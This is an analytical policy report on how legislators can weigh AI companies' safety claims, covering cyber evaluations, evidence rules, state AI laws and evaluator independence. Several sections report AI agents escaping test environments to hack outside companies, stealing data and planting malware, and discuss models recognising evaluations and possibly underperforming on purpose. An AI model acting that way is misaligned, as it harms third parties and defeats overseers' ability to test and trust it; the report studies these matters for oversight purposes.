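- On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.
- It finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.
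- It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

The April network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately left a way in. The institute also gave Mythos Preview access to the network, had nobody defending it, and imposed no penalty for setting off an alarm. It therefore said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

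For its December test, the institute built a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research, and this time left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

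| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of its typical time. Some coverage said the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that the five months was how long people took to build the test, and that nobody measured how long human attackers would take to pass it.

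Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model can reliably break into this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all 12 runs were on one network, so they provide little evidence about how many other networks it could break into.

The results are even weaker evidence about networks with people defending them. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for attacks. An attack typically took 15.4 hours, so an alert team might have had plenty of time to notice the model and shut it out, or the model might have hidden from them. The test can't show which would have happened, because the model had no reason to hide.

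Other conditions made the test easier or harder than a real attack. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network, although they still had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than it saw.

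The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's rating. They showed that the models met one of OpenAI's criteria, which is to plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute tested one network, so its results do not show what the models can do against "many well-defended systems". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, also found a large improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

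Real-world attacks don't yet look much like the December test. In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said the attackers weren't using any new kind of weakness and often relied on cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The best models' abilities are therefore a better guide to what attackers may soon be able to do than to what most of them are doing now.

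The tests did much more to confirm OpenAI's warning than its reassurance. OpenAI says the public version has strong safeguards, but the institute tested the model with them switched off. Its result gives the government good reason to care how well the safeguards work, but doesn't show that they work well. A legislator who hears OpenAI cite the December test should ask for a separate test of the safeguards.

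### When the models broke out of their tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and reached the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that no frontier system was publicly known to have done this before. The agent was looking for the answers to the test.

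Anthropic then reviewed its own records. It found that a contractor had put a test environment online by mistake months before, and that its models had then hacked three other companies, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic had noticed neither the theft nor the malware at the time.

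Both disclosures look like statements against interest, since they made the companies seem careless and led members of Congress to ask for sworn testimony. But a company gives up little by admitting what others are about to reveal. OpenAI couldn't count on keeping the incident secret because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity, whereas nobody seems to have been about to expose Anthropic.

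Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is generally open about its failures. If the victim of a failure already knows about it, an open company might disclose it with probability 0.95 and a secretive one with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a disclosure raises the legislator's estimate only to 54%. If nobody else knows, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.2. The ratio is then 3.5, and a disclosure raises the estimate to 78%.

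Anthropic probably deserves somewhat less credit than that. The contractor might have talked, or one of the three companies might have searched its own logs after hearing about Hugging Face. Disclosing was also less damaging by then, because OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity. If a secretive company would have had a 0.5 probability of disclosing under these pressures, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the estimate rises only to 58%.

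In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. Legislators can read company disclosures the same way. Anthropic would have had little reason to invent its admission that its models broke into three companies, because the admission is damaging. Its statement that a contractor's mistake was the cause is less damaging and needs separate evidence.

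OpenAI's account has a similar weak point. OpenAI says it also noticed the attack on Hugging Face, but Public Citizen, citing press reports, says in its letter that OpenAI didn't notice for a week. The timing matters more to a regulator than how clever the agent was, because it shows how well the company was watching. OpenAI's internal alerts and messages should show when it noticed.

Advertising is a poor explanation for why the companies disclosed the incidents, though the disclosures could also have worked as advertising. Freedman and Hadfield note that most reporting focused on the capabilities the incidents revealed. But a company that wanted to show off its model's hacking ability could publish a test result, as OpenAI did with Astra, without admitting that it had lost control of anything. Not all the incidents were very impressive, either. Models from Google and Meta also reached real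 systems during tests that summer, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they used basic methods in most of these cases.

The best independent support for the companies' accounts came from a similar failure at the AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests. This makes it easier to believe that such escapes are a real problem and not a story companies tell to sell models or win regulation. It also suggests that moving tests from companies to government won't make them safe.

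Freedman and Hadfield used the incidents to argue for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check companies' safety measures. Freedman also has a stake in the idea, because he runs Fathom, a group that supports it. The incidents partly support the argument, because a law that only required companies to report incidents they knew about would not have revealed Anthropic's any sooner. Anthropic didn't know about them until someone went back through the records. But this supports using government inspectors, or requiring companies to search their own logs, as much as it supports licensing private organisations.

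| Claim | Who gains if people believe it | Who could check | What the checks found | Support for the policy attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: smugglers are getting large numbers of AI chips into China | American AI developers; Nvidia gains from the denial | Customs officers and prosecutors | True. One guilty plea covers at least $160 million, and prosecutors allege much more | Good for more enforcement, weak for a lower licence limit |
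| Anthropic, 2025: AI did 80–90% of a spying campaign | Anthropic, as a seller of defensive tools and a supporter of rules | Anthropic, and the victims in part | Plausible, but no outsider has published a check of the percentage | Weak for any particular rule |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026: Chinese companies copy their models | Developers of closed models | The developers, intelligence agencies and the Chinese companies | US agencies agree that it happens on a large scale; how much it explains is in dispute | Fair for blocking accounts, unclear for chip controls |
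| OpenAI, 2026: its Astra models are "Critical" hacking risks | OpenAI, with security customers, though the rating also brings costs | Evaluators with access to versions without safeguards | Confirmed on one hardened network that nobody was actively defending | Good for requiring safeguards, but no evidence that OpenAI's are adequate |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026: their models broke into outside systems | Supporters of regulation; the companies gain some credit for openness | The companies, and the organisations they hacked | Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's; Anthropic's account rests mainly on its own records | Good for searching test records, but not for one kind of inspector over another |

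## Which procedures make a company's evidence checkable?

The checks on AI companies' security claims depended a good deal on luck and goodwill. Hugging Face happened to notice an intruder, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to give their models to a government institute. Courts and drug regulators regularly hear from companies with money at stake, so they can demand the underlying data and have rules for judging it.

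### How a court treats a paid expert

A company that brings a hired expert to a US federal civil trial usually has to send the other side a written report first. The report must state the expert's opinions, the data behind them, the expert's fee, and the cases in which the expert testified in the past four years. The other side's lawyers can then question the expert under oath for up to seven hours before the trial and cross-examine the expert in front of the jury. Those lawyers have often hired their own expert, who can tell them what to ask.

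The judge also decides whether the jury should hear the expert at all. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider:

- whether anyone can test the expert's theory, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published the work
- how often the method gives a wrong answer
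- whether there are standards for applying the method
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Judges can weigh these factors as they see fit. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the court also asked whether the experts had done their research independently or in order to testify. Policymakers can usefully ask the same about a company's tests, since a test that its engineers rely on is more believable than one it ran for a hearing.

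A judge might not have admitted Altman's 99% figure for GPT-4's refusals as evidence without knowing how often OpenAI misjudged the answers and whether anyone else had repeated the test.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, makes clear that judges shouldn't admit experts who have too little data and let the jury decide how much that matters, as some used to do. The side offering the expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods. The last requirement would be useful for AI, because a company can run a good test and then claim too much for it. For example, a model's refusal to help with known poisons doesn't show that it couldn't help design a new one.

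Cross-examination can expose a weak argument, but it doesn't give the court a neutral expert. Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint one, whom both sides can question. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported in 1998 that the evidence didn't support the link, which helped the manufacturers. A company with a good case can gain from a neutral expert, but judges seldom appoint them. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal judges said they had ever done so.

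### Why drug regulators ask for every trial

Before testing a new drug on people, a company has to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for the trial. When it applies to sell the drug, it has to submit the trials it has run, including the unsuccessful ones, with enough data for the FDA's statisticians to redo the analysis.

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and four colleagues used the agency's files to find out what doctors weren't seeing in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about it.

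| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed to favour the drug. Of all the trials, published or not, the FDA judged only 51% positive. The drugs still did better than placebos in the FDA's data, so the companies were right that they worked, but the articles made them look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the unpublished trials the companies had held back and how many the journals had turned down.

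The FDA could see the missing trials because it knew they existed. Since 2007, US law has also required sponsors to list most trials in a public register soon after they begin, and generally to post the results within a year of finishing. They must name in advance the main outcome they will measure, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one later.

Trial registration may matter even for researchers with nothing to sell. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when registration became usual, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Better standard care may explain some of the drop, because it leaves less for a new treatment to improve.

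Registration works much less well when nobody enforces it. Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law and found that only 41% had reported on time. Commercial sponsors reported on time more often than universities and hospitals.

AI developers could likewise file a list of tests with an agency before running them, so that officials could see which results were missing. Developers run far more tests than drug companies run trials, and they keep changing the tests, so a register would probably have to be limited to those a company intends to cite.

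### What a hearing lacks

A House member normally gets five minutes to question a witness. If a general answer takes two of them, there may be time for one follow-up, and the next member will often change the subject. House rules let a committee set aside up to an hour for longer questioning, split equally between the parties, and let staff ask questions too. With half an hour, a staff lawyer who had spent a week on a company's test reports could ask many more follow-up questions.

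Members also have no automatic right to see the documents behind the testimony. A committee can subpoena those documents, but it has to know what to ask for. A subpoena for "all safety evaluations" could bring in thousands of files, and the committee can request "the results of the March biology test" only if it knows the test took place.

Nobody at a congressional hearing rules on whether a claim is reliable. A measured result and a guess appear side by side in the transcript, and a company can later cite both as testimony to Congress. Congress couldn't simply require witnesses to satisfy the *Daubert* factors, which judges use to assess expert testimony, because it has to consider future dangers for which nobody has an error rate. But after a hearing, a committee's staff could publish a short note listing the main factual claims and the evidence the company supplied for each.

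### When a false statement is a crime

To convict a witness of perjury, a prosecutor must prove that the witness, while under oath, deliberately made a false statement that mattered to the inquiry and did not believe it to be true. Another federal law covers knowingly false statements made without an oath, including in a company's comments to an agency and in authorised congressional investigations. Each offence normally carries up to five years in prison.

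A witness can mislead without committing perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account, and he had. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the questioner should have noticed the evasion and pressed him. If a senator asks whether a model has ever attacked a real company and the witness describes the firm's testing programme instead, the senator has to repeat the question.

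Michael Cohen, a lawyer for Donald Trump, told two congressional committees in a 2017 written statement that work on a proposed tower in Moscow had ended in January 2016. The work had continued for months after that, and Cohen pleaded guilty in 2018. He was easier to convict because his claim included a date, which records could show was wrong.

A prosecutor can rarely show that a witness didn't believe a forecast, and an assurance such as "our safeguards are strong" may be too vague to be false. Even clear lies seldom lead to a conviction. In *The Perjury Paradox* (2007), the lawyer P. J. Meitl counted only six people convicted of perjury or related charges for lying to Congress since the 1940s.

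The law on false statements also punishes people who deliberately conceal an important fact, but generally only if they had a legal duty to reveal it. A company usually has no legal duty to disclose a failed test in its testimony, but a law requiring it to report the test would create one.

### What the state AI laws add

AI has nothing like the FDA's files yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several laws and investigations have started to change this.

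| Source of evidence | What it supplies | What an official can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Whether testimony matches the company's written commitments | Little direct view of whether the company follows its plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | The same, with earlier news of incidents | Incidents that the company doesn't notice |
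| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Whether an outsider's findings match the company's account | Anything outside the audit's scope |
| European Commission's powers, since August 2026 | Documents and access to models | The company's results, by running tests again | Possibly research before release |
| US Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, October 2026 | Internal records, and testimony from executives later | Whether public claims match what the company knew | Whether forecasts will come true |
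| Government testing institutes | Models that companies choose to share | What a model can do under test conditions | How the company uses and guards the model |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new frontier model before or when they release it, including how much they used outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but they have to explain why and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena would know the missing text exists.

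California's law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor in a perjury case has to prove what the witness believed, whereas California could argue that no reasonable company would have made the claim. The ban also covers statements outside the required reports, but no court has decided whether the state could apply it to testimony before Congress.

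New York's shorter deadline will help only if the event counts as an incident. SB 53's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A model that broke into three companies without hurting anyone might not qualify. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer covered.

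Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The benefit will depend on what the auditors measure. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own plan, a developer that promises little will pass easily. Even then, the audit would give legislators an independent check on a chief executive's testimony that the company follows its plan.

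### Powers to demand documents and models

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers of general-purpose models for documents, run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts to help. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

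The European Commission can fine a company that carelessly gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. American prosecutors would have to prove that a company lied deliberately, and Congress can't easily punish an incomplete answer, so a company's reply to the Commission may be more reliable than its testimony to Congress. An American legislator could ask a company whether its testimony agrees with what it told the Commission.

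The Commission's power may not cover everything a legislator wants to know. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, on 14 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy, and planned to make top executives testify, according to Stanciuc. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI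 over safety incidents* reported that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

The request for marketing materials may be the most useful part. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its engineers were recording frequent failures, the FTC could compare the advertising with the engineers' records. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

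But the FTC is investigating what companies told customers, which may differ from what they told Congress. It also must keep most of what it collects confidential, though it can give documents to a congressional committee that asks. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs a White House group on superintelligence, so a legislator should look at what the FTC chooses to release and when.

### Government testers and the bills in Congress

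A government institute can test a model directly, which avoids many arguments about what a company meant. But the AI Security Institute describes independent evaluations as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The model may change a month later, and testing it doesn't show whether the company's staff ignore alarms or whether thieves could steal the weights.

Testers also often need the company's permission. Apollo Research (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, notes that several developers have voluntarily given outsiders access to models before release. A company can therefore offer its safest model for testing and hold back one it has doubts about. The FDA doesn't have this problem, because a company can't sell a new drug without showing the agency its trials.

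Three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would each set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what officials could see:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so officials could examine the evidence while the company still needed their consent.
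- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could compare what executives say with how employees work.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, at least in the version that Freedman and Hadfield described in August, officials could read a licensed private organisation's judgment of whether a company's safety plan keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

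Under the last of these, officials would also need to check the private organisations themselves.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

METR, the evaluator at the center of this argument, is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. It relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it does accept "significant free tokens" from companies, meaning free use of their models, for both evaluations and its own research. METR therefore has something to lose if a company withdraws them.

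Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the money can also reach evaluators through charities. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between all of them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he looks for gaps in AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. He says that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

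Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that any evaluation was wrong. The drug and tobacco research still gives good reason to take them seriously, because a funder's influence can be hard to see in a finished report. The pending job offer is probably his best example. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it now, even if the evaluation's funding creates no conflict of interest.

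Some of the ties are personal. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that many would fail the independence rules for accountants.

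Auditing can draw on a large profession of accountants, but few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a developer. Ruling out everyone with past ties to a developer would leave evaluators who are easier to fool. In Murrie's experiment, experts favored their own side more when they used the tool that left more to judgment. This suggests that a legislator can rely more on METR to determine whether a model completed a task than to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

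Paying evaluators from a common fund would make each one less dependent on the company it examines. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money, initially through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract, but the companies could still do so together. The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research also shows the risk of letting an industry body choose the projects. A fixed levy that a public agency distributes would be safer.

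Access may be a stronger form of pressure than money. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the terms:

- A company could leave the exercise without METR saying so, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
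- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material mattered a lot to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither easy to defend nor very relevant.

METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. It also says that no company had a right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR had asked the company to confirm important assumptions on a checklist but couldn't publish the answers. METR could use the answers in its own assessment, but a legislator had to trust METR's account of them.

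METR has published unfavorable findings despite these limits. In March 2026, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept working with METR, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

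Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw this access whenever it likes. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for protection against retaliation, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and redactions limited in time and purpose. A company could sign a contract on those terms now, but only a law could stop it from letting the contract expire.

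The letter also says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. Anthropic is using the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, and the two announced a partnership in 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Although METR's friendships are more awkward, Accenture appears to have more revenue at risk if it upsets Anthropic.

It would help if evaluators tested precise claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. The developer would have to replace "our monitoring is strong" with something like "our monitoring catches 95% of attempts to copy the weights". Once the company had put that in writing, it would be harder for it to give Congress a more favorable account.

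### Why the FTC's inquiry reached METR

The FTC's investigation covers METR as well as the developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that an official confirmed this on 30 September and that the FTC planned to request information from METR. None of the official comments in the press explained why METR was included.

METR may simply have useful evidence, since it has seen private information from four developers and investigated the Hugging Face incident. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an official told the New York Post Ferguson had opened the inquiry before that incident, so the incident doesn't explain why the inquiry began. Alternatively, the FTC may doubt METR's independence. Curi reported that some White House officials considered existing evaluators too close to the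 top companies.

METR's files could show what its public reports don't, such as what companies asked it to remove. But companies may tell an evaluator less once they know that an agency can demand its notes. A law giving evaluators a right to see the information would reduce this problem, because they would no longer depend on companies to share it voluntarily.

### When the model suspects a test

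Even an independent evaluator with full access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use evaluations to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

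Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model changed its behaviour. But suppose, as a worst case, that only the other 4% of runs show how it would normally act. An evaluator who saw no bad behaviour in 500 tests would then have 20 informative results. Those 20 results are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14%, while 500 informative ones would have put the limit at about 0.6%.

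A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines reassuring results more than warnings. If a model breaks into a test network, it is capable of doing so, whether or not it suspected a test. But a model that fails may have failed on purpose, and one that behaves well may be doing so only because it suspects a test.

Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to examine records of what models did in real work, which evaluators can do only if companies keep those records and give them access.

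## Are former employees, rivals and critics more reliable witnesses?

An outside evaluator sees only what a company agrees to show. Former employees may have seen much more, and the company no longer pays them. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from former and current employees of the leading AI companies. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reported that the council was weighing ten AI bills and that all 51 members were sitting together for the first time since 2022.

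Three former researchers gave warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and previously worked at OpenAI, testified voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

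The representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly reassured the council. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that they said their systems were already improving people's lives and that safety was their priority. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, sent nobody despite a subpoena.

### What the witnesses could know first hand

Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He was in a position to see this himself until September. Amodei had already said much the same about who writes the code, and the companies could test the claim about careless checking against their records of who reviewed each change.

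But Coxon worked at Anthropic only briefly. According to the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he had worked there for three years, but he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months, so most of the three years must have been at OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would lead to corners being cut. Admitting that he hadn't seen this weakens his case, which makes the rest of what he says about Anthropic easier to believe.

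Turner described events he took part in. He said he tried to stop a deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Google has the emails and the dated contract, so it could easily show if he was wrong.

Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had reached the open internet before the Hugging Face attack. He had left OpenAI two years earlier, in 2024, so he was relying on what others had found. He may well be right, but a council member who treated him as an insider confirming the published accounts would be counting the same evidence twice.

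The companies chose their own witnesses. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the witnesses' job titles, and judging by these, three of the four worked on policy. The fourth, Anthropic's Logan Graham, ran a technical team that tests models for dangerous abilities. A policy director can explain what a company wants from a law but may never have read the log of a failed test.

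Council Speaker Julie Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* reported that Meta's Shane Cahill said he didn't have the precise framework in front of him. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best".

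That was a little unfair, since nobody knows how to measure this risk. Dwyer then gave Menin something more useful than a number by saying that OpenAI shouldn't train models without "an extremely strong case" that it can keep them under human control. If OpenAI follows that rule, it should be able to produce the case for whatever it is training now, and Menin could have asked for it.

The former employees' numbers are guesses too, though people who have worked with unreleased models have more to base a guess on. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. His, Coxon's and Turner's figures are for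 different outcomes, so they can't be averaged or treated as estimates of the same risk.

All three witnesses were worried, but a legislator also can't infer much from that about how common the worry is, because Menin had asked whistleblowers to come forward. If 5,000 people work at the leading companies or have recently left, and only 2% of them are as worried as Coxon, that is still 100 people, far more than a panel needs. An anonymous survey of staff would be a better measure. Hubinger's reply at least shows that the worry isn't confined to people who quit.

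### Interests that outlast the job

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees receive only after working for a set time. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any. The company went public in November, around when his shares were due. His leaving then is good evidence that he was sincere. He is also a useful witness against the theory that companies talk about danger as a marketing stunt, because he can say what his colleagues believed in private. He wrote that they "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, though they could all be wrong.

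Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. This makes his general warning slightly more credible, because a warning that leads to limits on the whole industry could lower the value of his shares. It would make an accusation against Anthropic alone slightly less credible, because hurting a rival might raise their value.

Contracts can also keep former employees quiet. Confidentiality terms bar them from revealing company secrets, and non-disparagement terms bar them from criticising the company even without revealing any. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign such terms. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them, and he kept the shares. Before that, a legislator would have been wrong to be reassured by how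 few former employees criticised OpenAI.

A subpoena can help here, because a private contract generally can't block testimony that the law compels, so Kokotajlo and Turner may have been freer to answer questions than if they had volunteered.

Some former employees sell their stories. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir about the company in March 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the book false and persuaded an arbitrator to stop her from promoting it, citing a non-disparagement agreement. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. She stood to profit from the attention but also faced a legal risk for speaking, so considering only one of these would misrepresent her incentives.

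Some former employees join a competitor. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote in May 2024 that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. His criticism suited Anthropic, but it would also explain why he chose to work there.

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, the research group that assessed Anthropic's training delay. The group would have much less to do if he decided the danger was small. Public standing creates a similar pressure. Coxon was little known until his resignation post, which Mills reported had over 115 million views, and changing his mind now would embarrass him.

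David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the same time, may know more than any of them about what companies leave out. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Companies cite such reports to governments as evidence. In a 3 October essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

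Whether a culture is "broken" is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI can answer with its own. Robinson could settle more by naming the test results that appeared in his drafts but not in the published reports. In September, Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face breach, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Someone who used to write the company's reports could tell Hawley which documents to ask for.

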